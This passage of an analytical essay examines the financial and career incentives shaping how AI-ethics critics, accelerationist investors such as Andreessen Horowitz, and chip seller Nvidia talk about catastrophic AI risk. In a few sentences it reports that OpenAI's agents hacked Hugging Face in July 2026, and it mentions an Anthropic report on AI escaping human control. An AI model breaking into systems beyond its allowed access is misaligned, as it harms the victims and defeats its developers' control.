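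The comparison is a strong argument for dealing with these arrests before extinction risk, because a city could stop most of them by forbidding police to rely on a photo match alone, while nobody knows which law would prevent extinction. It is a much weaker argument about how likely extinction is. Experts disagree, with guesses ranging from zero to 90 percent, but their disagreement would support a low estimate only if someone could show that the high guesses were wrong.

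The critics also have a theory about why prosperous people worry about extinction. As Bristow and colleagues summarise it, elites are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else suffers first, so the only AI disaster they can picture happening to them is one that kills everybody. Margaret Mitchell made a similar point about the 2023 pause letter when she told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". But if safe, rich people underrate wrongful arrests because they will never suffer one, then by the same reasoning critics who have spent years with the victims may underrate dangers that have no victims yet.

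Bender and Hanna criticise AI companies as well as philosophers who worry about AI risk. Bender told the BBC that the labs' warnings are "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and that they draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, she and Hanna write that people who cared about humanity's future would be campaigning to cut carbon emissions. Instead, the two see a rush to build ever-larger models that use more and more energy. This criticism is fair when applied to the labs, but not to PauseAI and MIRI, which want that rush to stop.

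Some of the critics' case is also out of date. Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024, when an AI system acting outside its makers' control could still be dismissed as science fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Nobody died, and the incident was far from extinction, but it showed that losing control of AI can harm a real victim, which is the kind of evidence these critics ask for.

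### A system nobody can test

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the leading labs' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what a human mind can do. They trace this goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism, the wish to radically enhance humans through technology, the backbone of the bundle and says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Gebru says she was shocked by how directly the early writing on AGI drew on these ideas.

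Torres says that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner both imagine a future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In the summary of their paper on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres add that the builders of AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability.

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, calls the search for links to eugenics "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. They quoted Hinton as saying that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out the rest of his sentence, in which he said that bias was happening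 now and needed urgent action. Häggström concedes that some facts fit Gebru and Torres's account, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorse safety and race ahead anyway.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. In the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. An engineer who certifies a bridge knows roughly what traffic and wind it must withstand, but the maker of a system meant to do anything has no comparable list of conditions to test.

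Anyone who accepts that nobody will be able to certify AGI should be more worried about the labs building it. Gebru and Torres therefore come close to PauseAI's position on whether companies should build AGI, although they reject most of its supporters' reasons. A survey that measured only people's estimates of the probability of extinction would not show this agreement.

### Electricity, and a missing reference class

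Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also critics, but they don't think AI is a con. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class it with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed the world. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species.

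Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on the delay between inventing a method and using it widely. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the two researchers expect hospitals, courts and banks to take up AI slowly too, which would leave people time to keep control. They accept that AI could cause serious accidents and help criminals. They would respond by making society more resilient, for instance through better defences against hacking. They oppose restricting advanced models to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave a single point of failure.

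This is the most testable version of the critics' case, because researchers can measure how slowly AI is adopted. But slow adoption is weak evidence about accidents inside the companies that build the most capable models, since a system wouldn't need hospitals to adopt it before it could escape from a lab. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell also noted that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A politician who quotes Narayanan and Kapoor to oppose all AI regulation is therefore misusing their argument.

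AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people calculate them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp note that probabilities about AGI are opinions collected by polling experts and, unlike the odds of a coin flip, can't be checked by repetition. Multiplying such an opinion by trillions of future lives makes it look like a result. They also suspect that forecasters favour disasters with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any great danger. Müller and Spielkamp consider this path to collapse about as plausible as a rogue AI, but it gets far less attention from longtermists.

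Their objection to invented precision is sound, but it also applies to confident low estimates. If no record of past cases can justify 20 percent, none can justify a millionth of a percent either. People can also make the case for safety work without counting future lives. Häggström still considers the core longtermist argument valid but has become less enthusiastic about using it in public debate. He thinks the simpler point that AI may kill us and our families would persuade more of his opponents.

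### Foundations

The critics' organisations get most of their funding from large American foundations. Between 2019 and 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations made at least eleven grants to three of the best known: DAIR, AI for the People and the Algorithmic Justice League, whose founder, Joy Buolamwini, showed that facial analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women. The eleven grants total about $6.8 million, some of it spread over five years, which is less than Coefficient Giving's grant to one mathematicians' institute.

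Foundations have since pledged larger sums. In November 2023, ten promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. In October 2025, a coalition of ten, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI with a pledge of $500 million over five years. If spent evenly, that is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. A proposal about extinction might qualify under security, but one about workplace surveillance would fit the priorities much more easily.

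These grants give researchers a mild incentive to rate extinction risk low. A DAIR researcher who decided that extinction mattered more than exploited data workers would have to persuade the Ford Foundation that the new work was still the project it had agreed to fund. But the foundations probably don't care what grantees say about p(doom) in interviews, and at least one of them, the Packard Foundation, funds both kinds of work. It belongs to Humanity AI and also supports METR.

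Someone who cared only about funding would leave AI ethics for AI safety, which has far more money. Gebru told Truthdig that effective altruists' money had put them at the forefront of her field and that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She gives something up by refusing that money, which counts in favour of her sincerity. It is hard to say how much, because a safety funder would have little reason to hire, for example, a sociologist of data work who changed her opinion but not her subject.

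### Company money in universities

Some critics also turn down money from the industry they study. The AI Now Institute, which works on the power of technology companies, refuses corporate donations. Computer science professors seldom avoid industry money in this way. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compared technology companies' gifts to universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research on smoking. They examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, but could not determine the funding of 52. Large technology companies had given money to 48 of the other 83, or 58 percent.

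The share was the same among those who worked on AI ethics. When the Abdallas also counted internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie to the industry. The true value of the main figure could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the 52 researchers with missing CVs had company money, to 74 percent, if all of them did. The wider measure counts a student internship the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. The Abdallas also did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers say about the companies, so their numbers show how common the ties are but not what effect they have.

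Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft raised the same worry about the field's own conference in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, publishes much of the critics' research and has accepted sponsorship from technology companies. The paper draws on medicine and public health, where people have long worried about companies paying for evaluations of their own products.

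Companies can shape a research field without giving professors anything. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and sorted them into eight categories with help from an OpenAI model. They concluded that ethics and bias now get attention only from the academics, while the companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of academic ones dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion.

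Company papers are also cited far more often. Across generative AI as a whole, Strauss and colleagues counted 119,845 citations to 1,527 company papers and 78,858 to 3,578 academic ones, or about 78 citations per paper against 22, with credit for joint papers divided among the authors' institutions. This gives young researchers who want to influence the field a reason to study what the companies study. The Omidyar Network, one of the sponsors of Humanity AI, helped fund this research, and its main recommendation, that outsiders should get access to data on AI in use, would benefit academics, but sceptics can easily check the citation counts.

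The company funding that the Abdallas documented is a good reason to wonder what academics leave out about companies, but almost no reason to expect a low estimate of catastrophic risk in particular. Suppose a technology company pays for the doctoral students of a professor who studies biased hiring software. She has an obvious reason to go easy on that company's hiring software. Whether she has a reason to belittle extinction depends on what the company wants people to think, and companies differ, as their split over the 2023 extinction statement showed. Some companies even pay people to take the danger seriously. Müller and Spielkamp note that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI.

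### What a career rewards

Ruth, a hypothetical sociologist, has spent twelve years studying how hiring software treats older applicants. She publishes at FAccT and in social science journals, where reviewers expect interviews, audits or court records. She can meet that standard with a paper on applicants whom the software rejected, but not with one on how likely AI is to kill everyone in 2035, because no data from 2035 exists yet. Even if her reviewers have no opinion about extinction, Ruth can't build a career studying it, because they ask for evidence of harm that has already happened.

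Ruth's expertise would also lose value if legislators came to fear for human survival, because they would invite people who can tell whether a model hides its goals. They might still need her, though. Häggström quotes Scott Alexander's view that the companies cannot control their AIs, and that people who want less racist AI and people who fear murderous AI should therefore be on the same side. If a company can't stop its software from marking down a 58-year-old, that is some evidence about how well it would control something more powerful, and Ruth knows more about such failures than most alignment researchers do. She could present her work that way and gain from the alarm, but only if she were willing to be associated with the people who fear murderous AI.

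An ethics critic who came to take catastrophic AI risk seriously could keep her post, her grants and her findings and still lose friends, which may be her largest loss. According to Bristow and colleagues, the two sides have insulted each other for years. Ethics researchers have called their opponents' worries a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and people in the alignment camp have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". If she told her colleagues that the risk of catastrophe might be 10 percent, many of them would think she had joined the people who belittled their work.

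Häggström, himself a participant in the debate, expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet. In his reading of the literature, such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists, while safety researchers rarely objected to the ethicists' actual work. This difference need not reflect the character of either camp, since the ethicists have less money and therefore more reason to complain about how funding is divided.

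He also guesses at his opponents' psychology, though he admits that this is speculation. He suggests that speakers who open every talk with a joke about the *Terminator* films may come to believe the joke, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill both. He speculates because he thinks ethicists rarely give good arguments against existential risk, so something else must explain their view. But the testing problem and the slow spread of technology are arguments, whether or not they succeed, and he has a stake in finding that the other side has none.

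Books and press attention tie a critic to a position much as they tie Yudkowsky to his. Bender and Hanna host a podcast called *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which grew out of a series of livestreams mocking a Google researcher's essay. In May 2026 they mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark, with an episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). If either host came to think that Tegmark had a point, she would have to say so to an audience that comes to hear him ridiculed. Narayanan and Kapoor have a milder version of the problem. The Jotwell reviewer predicted that "AI as normal technology" could become a bumper-sticker phrase, and it is awkward to abandon a phrase that other people have adopted.

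Critics who win public attention don't easily gain influence over policy. Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that educating the public had gone well but educating policymakers had been "really awful". She spoke on the morning the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A critic in that position could lose readers by changing her mind but has hardly any access to government to lose. The reverse is roughly true of an evaluator such as METR.

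### Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper. She co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, Mitchell and others. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the employees' names off it. She set out conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her, partly because she had complained about discrimination at work.

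The press mostly took Gebru's side. Bender's page on *Stochastic Parrots* lists headlines from that week, including one in *MIT Technology Review* about the paper that "forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell, the team's other leader, about two months later.

Gebru's refusal to back down is good evidence that she believed what the paper said, since she could have kept a senior job by removing some names from it. It isn't evidence about extinction, which the paper did not discuss. Like Kokotajlo, she also gained something from her loss. Within a year, Ford and MacArthur had each given $1 million to DAIR, her new institute. TIME put her on its 2022 list of the hundred most influential people and later profiled her. She had little reason to expect any of this when she argued with her managers.

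Her colleagues saw what such an argument could lead to. Outsiders in 2021 should therefore have read little into a Google researcher's silence about a language model's flaws, just as silence from former OpenAI staff meant little while exit agreements bound them. When such criticism is missing, a company's AI looks fairer and more reliable than its own staff believe it is.

The dismissal may also have made critics less willing to listen when companies later warned of catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues write that some of the firms that penalised ethics researchers now invest in alignment, or at least pay lip service to it. The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement two and a half years after Google parted with Gebru. Someone who watched the company treat a paper on energy and bias as a nuisance has reason to distrust its professed concern for humanity. That distrust comes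 from experience, not mere resentment, but it bears only on Google's sincerity.

### Does alarm crowd out present harms?

Much of the critics' complaint assumes that attention is scarce and that discussion of extinction uses it up. Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. Suppose a Senate committee's staff spend 100 hours a month on AI, 70 of them on present harms and 30 on catastrophe. If alarm raises the catastrophe share to 50 hours and the total stays the same, time on present harms falls to 50 hours. If the alarm also persuades the committee to raise the total to 130 hours, present harms get 80, ten more than before.

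Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on ordinary people in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They studied 10,800 participants across three online experiments and registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

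An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes, even found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias.

But a survey participant can be "very concerned" about both deepfakes and extinction, while a senator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about one can't spend it on the other, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said just after reading headlines, so their results can't show how three years of such headlines affected legislators' schedules or grant committees' budgets, which is what most of the critics are complaining about.

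The record is mixed. Häggström cites a review of the months after the pause letter by an analyst who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Schumer held nine forums, including the eighth on doomsday and others on subjects such as elections, workers and privacy. The British government's AI summit that November fits the critics' story better, because three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with the rest.

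Funding for work on present harms grew over the same period. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than its three previous grants to the group combined, and gave DAIR another $1.1 million that month. The $200 million and $500 million pledges came later. But nobody can know what the foundations would have given if the pause letter had never appeared. They might have given more, or they might have given less if alarm about AI prompted their trustees' interest.

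The analyst also modelled Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. Most other topics hardly moved. These estimates are reliable only if no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when ChatGPT was always in the news. Perhaps more telling, Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around the time extinction was in the headlines. Journalists who report an alarming claim need someone to dispute it, so the critics' audience may depend partly on the talk of extinction they want to end.

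Crowding out looks most plausible for work inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found that the big labs' attention to model bias had waned while their research on alignment and testing grew. But fear of extinction need not be the cause. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Alignment research also makes chatbots follow instructions, which customers pay for, so even a lab unconcerned about extinction would have reasons to make the same shift.

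The evidence that alarm about extinction takes resources from work on present harms is thin, and the critics who state this as fact are too confident. This affects their incentives less than one might expect, because those depend on what the critics believe. Ruth, like everyone else, can't observe what Ford would have done without the pause letter. But she knows that safety research attracts far more money than her own field, and if she believes the two are competing, she has a reason to want extinction to sound silly, even if she is wrong about the competition.

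Most ethics critics, then, are under pressure to state a lower catastrophic risk. This pressure comes more from reviewers, colleagues, readers and the fear of being crowded out than from whoever pays them. It is probably weakest for Narayanan and Kapoor, who have committed to a forecast they could revise gradually, and strongest for people whose public role is to ridicule the other camp. Corporate funding could push stated risk up or down, depending on the company.

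Dislike of the companies could even lead some critics to rate the risk higher, because the fear that a product might kill everyone is the most powerful reason anyone has offered for restraining its sellers. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the ethics critics, signed the November statement against Anthropic that warned about AI escaping human control. She probably had less to lose by agreeing with the safety camp than she would have in 2023, since this time the target was a company worth $1.5 trillion.

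## Accelerationist investors

Accelerationist investors agree with most ethics critics that talk of extinction is a distraction, but they want companies to build AI faster. They criticise the ethics critics as harshly as they criticise the safety camp. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as names for what he called a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society about technology.

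### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen argues mainly that delaying AI kills people. He expects AI to find cures and prevent car crashes and pandemics, so in the manifesto he calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Earlier in 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he had called developing AI "a moral obligation". He cites nuclear power as a warning, because he thinks excessive caution kept Western countries from building reactors on a large scale. He considers this perhaps their worst mistake in his lifetime.

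About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a two-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and it would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a million deaths a year, the threshold would fall to 0.025 percentage points. So the case for speed should persuade people who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful and think a delay would do little to make it safer. Andreessen argues at length for the first belief but offers much less support for the second.

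He doubts the danger mainly because electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off what he calls a moral panic, and society survived them. He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't prove that there is nothing to fear. He recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions. But a collection of alarms that look silly today can't be used to estimate how often alarms are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that were right, such as those about asbestos. History also couldn't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

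Andreessen also makes a weaker argument, quoted in Fortune (2023), that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. But software doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program plays to win, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

His case against concentrated control is better. In the manifesto he borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never know as much as the people who buy and sell, and he also opposes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture. Somebody would have to enforce a slowdown, and whoever decided who may build advanced AI might be very hard to remove. Accelerationists who fear this take at least one catastrophic risk seriously, that of a permanent dictatorship run on AI. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, worries about who would win if America slowed down. According to the Los Angeles Times'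 *Why Andreessen Horowitz’s massive funding round signals a shift* (2026), he called the technology landscape "intensely competitive with China" and said the firm wanted America to win the next hundred years of technology.

### Posters, funds and chip sellers

People with very different stakes make these arguments. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that Guillaume Verdon started under the name Beff Jezos. Andreessen put Verdon's account first in the manifesto's list of "patron saints". Someone who posts e/acc slogans may own no AI shares and stand to lose only followers and a cause, although Verdon also founded a chip company. Partners in a venture firm invest mostly other people's money and keep part of the gains. Nvidia, which sells processors for training and running AI models, makes money whichever lab does best, as long as the labs keep buying.

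### How a venture fund earns money

A venture fund pools money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys shares in young companies, and usually has about ten years to sell the shares and return the proceeds. The firm that manages the fund typically charges an annual fee of about 2 percent of the money and keeps about 20 percent of any profit. At those rates, the managers of a $1 billion fund would collect $20 million a year even if every investment failed.

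Fund managers earn far more if they find a winner. Leaving fees aside, suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail, seven return what the fund paid, and one grows fiftyfold. The fund ends up with $2.85 billion, and the managers keep $370 million of the profit. If the winner had failed too, the fund would have had only $350 million left and the managers would have had no profit to share. They therefore look for companies that might become enormous, and they gain little from caution that helps them avoid one failure but also makes them miss the winner.

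The ten-year limit rewards fast returns. A fund that triples its investors' money in five years earns them about 25 percent a year, but only 17 percent if a pause stretches the five years to seven. Lower returns make it harder for the managers to raise their next fund, which would pay them another decade of fees.

Harm to outsiders hardly affects the fund's expected return. Suppose the winner, now worth $2.5 billion to the fund, has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the fund can lose no more than its stake, so its expected loss is $2.5 million, falling to zero once it sells its shares. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. But if other people get 98 percent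 of the benefit, they may well suffer most of the harm too.

Extinction is different because it would kill the partners and their families. They have the same personal reason to avoid it as anyone else, but it makes no difference to how they should run the fund, because the fund's investors would die too. Smaller disasters could cost them money, since legislators might respond with rules that hurt every AI company they own. Reactor accidents did much to produce the caution that Andreessen deplores, so a far-sighted AI investor would want to prevent the first serious AI accident, though one who plans to sell within five years has less reason to care.

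### What Andreessen Horowitz holds

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reported in March 2026 that it managed $106 billion, according to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model*. It had raised more than $15 billion that January. In August, it raised a $1.1 billion hardware fund, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*. *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026) reported that the firm added $1.75 billion to its growth fund days later.

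| Fund | Size | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | $8.5 billion | Mature start-ups, such as the software maker Databricks |
| Infrastructure | $1.7 billion | AI companies, including makers of tools for developers |
| Applications | $1.7 billion | AI companies |
| American Dynamism | About $1.2 billion | Defence and other technology that serves the national interest |
| Machine Age | $1.1 billion | AI hardware, such as chips, memory and networking |

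At the typical 2 percent fee, the $15 billion from January alone would bring in $300 million a year, though the firm may charge a different rate.

Andreessen Horowitz badly needed some large wins, since most of its funds since 2016 had paid their investors little by the end of 2024, according to data obtained by Newcomer. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for around $8 billion. Andreessen Horowitz's shares in the two companies were worth more than $8 billion, about 25 times the $320 million it had invested over roughly two years. If the firm keeps the usual 20 percent of profits and the funds involved made money overall, it would receive about $1.5 billion.

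SpaceX paid in stock, so the sale gave Andreessen Horowitz a stake in a frontier lab. In 2024 the firm had also invested in Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and in Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, and Sutskever signed the extinction statement. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. A fund can profit from a company built on Musk's belief that AI will be enormously powerful without sharing his fear of it.

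Other venture capitalists backed Anthropic itself and gained from its listing, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* noted. So the way venture funds earn money doesn't make every investor publicly oppose AI warnings.

### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, was the White House's AI and crypto adviser from January 2025 to March 2026. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still held and linked 449 of them to AI. Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said that the story of a conflict of interest was false, that he had followed ethics rules requiring him to sell only some kinds of AI holdings, and that the job had cost him money.

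The count and the reply can both be right, because ethics officials can permit a holding that still gives its owner a reason to want light regulation. But the number of holdings is a poor measure of how much the owner stands to gain. Hundreds of small investments may be worth less than one large one, and by 2025 almost any software company had some tie to AI. The president also wanted fast AI development, so he probably chose an investor who already believed in it.

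Sacks answered Amodei's call for a slowdown after he had left the job. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he said Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own work if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but shouldn't use the danger to seek special regulatory treatment. "You guys are the frontier," he told them. This is a fair challenge to labs that say they must keep building because others will. But Sacks could benefit if they slowed down, because he invests in other AI companies that could then catch up.

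### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned a week before Anthropic's listing, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia still agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared sales of advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which many people took as an attack on Nvidia, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*. Business Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hints at end of investments in OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Huang said in March 2026 that the Anthropic investment and a $30 billion investment in OpenAI would probably be Nvidia's last in those companies.

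When Anthropic listed in November, Nvidia bought about $10 billion of shares at the offer price. At the record price of 3 December, they were worth about $14.7 billion. The six other companies that bought shares in the same private sale, named in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), also supply chips, memory or computing power. Such investments can pay for the investors' own products. Under a 2025 partnership, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO*.

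Nvidia also guarantees some of the industry's debts, which gives it another reason to fear a halt. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings*, a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to an AI firm. If the firm stops paying, the chips are leased to someone else or sold to repay the lender, and Nvidia covers a shortfall of up to 25 percent of the deal. If the company borrowed $4 billion and the chips fetched only $3.2 billion, for example, Nvidia would owe the remaining $800 million. A long halt to frontier training could cause many AI firms to stop paying at once, when few buyers wanted used chips.

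Nvidia's interests therefore conflict. As a shareholder, it benefits when investors trust Anthropic, but as a chip seller, it loses money if governments take Anthropic's warnings seriously enough to restrict exports or stop training. Chip sales probably influence what its executives say about catastrophic risk more than the shares do, because a halt in training would hurt sales to every lab at once. Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic shares is good evidence that it expects Anthropic to grow and buy more chips, but it hardly shows that Huang came to agree with Amodei.

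### Politics, founders and a public record

Andreessen says in the manifesto that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disagrees. The manifesto's list of patron saints supports Meyer's view, since it includes Hayek, Milton Friedman and the Ayn Rand hero John Galt. A high estimate of extinction risk is unwelcome to a libertarian because the obvious remedies let governments decide what companies may build.

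Andreessen stands to profit from the policies he favors. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which their firm invests in. Outsiders can't tell from what the two men say how much of their position comes from political belief and how much from financial interest. As a rough comparison, many e/acc posters reach the same conclusions without owning any part of an AI company, so money isn't needed to explain the belief. Money may still explain why the firm promotes it so heavily, including through a $100 million political network.

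Venture firms also need founders to like them, because the most promising start-ups can choose whose money to take. Not Boring's *a16z*, a friendly profile by a former adviser to the firm's crypto arm, calls Andreessen Horowitz the best-marketed firm in venture capital. A partner who said in public that AI might kill everyone would give AI founders reason to wonder whether the firm would back them against a regulator.

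Andreessen would find it awkward to abandon his public optimism, and his firm keeps adding to the record. On New Year's Day, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their 2023 podcast episode about the manifesto. Their reputations are safer than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because an AI disaster could embarrass them only if people survived it.

### Powerful, but nothing to worry about

Investors have a clear reason to say that AI is powerful. *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* (Hale, 2026) reported that Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast in June 2026 that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier. *AI泡沫破了吗？* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that Horowitz said in October that he wasn't worried about demand for OpenAI and Anthropic shares because the two companies threatened nearly every other asset an investor might own. The safety camp starts from much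 the same premise but disagrees with Andreessen and Horowitz about whether people will stay in control of something that powerful. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, questioned whether the technology qualifies as AGI at all, Asianet Newsable reported.

Some investors also gain from fear, if a start-up can sell protection. Andreessen Horowitz profited from the cloud security company Wiz and backs the defence company Anduril. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (2026) reported the firm's warning in November 2026 that AI was making attacks on software faster and cheaper. That warning is hard to dispute after the attack on Hugging Face, and it also helps to sell security software. Start-ups have much less to sell against the risk of extinction. People worried about that risk usually propose slower development,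 which would reduce the value of most of the firm's AI holdings.

An accelerationist investor therefore does best when people believe that AI is powerful enough to justify its price and safe enough to leave alone. This gives such investors an incentive to play up AI's capability and play down catastrophic risk. The two claims become harder to combine as AI improves, because a system that can do almost anything could also do a great deal of damage. Andreessen combines them by insisting that a machine can't want anything, so his stake gives readers more reason to check that claim than any other part of his argument.

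## Whether warnings of catastrophe help or hurt a lab's business

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say AI is enormously powerful and could kill everyone. According to the hype thesis, that warning is good for business because it attracts customers and investors, helps labs recruit, leads to rules that favour the leading labs, and distracts people from harm AI already does. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The evidence for distraction is thin, and whether rules favour the leading labs depends on which rules governments adopt. The claims about customers, investors and recruits are easier to check, because in 2026 Anthropic disclosed its accounts and sold shares, and both labs had to decide whether to act on their warnings.

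### Doom trolling

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on the possibility that AI will design its own successors and escape human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such publicity "doom trolling". He argues that a company should stop at once and try to stop its rivals if it believes its own warnings, and that otherwise it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

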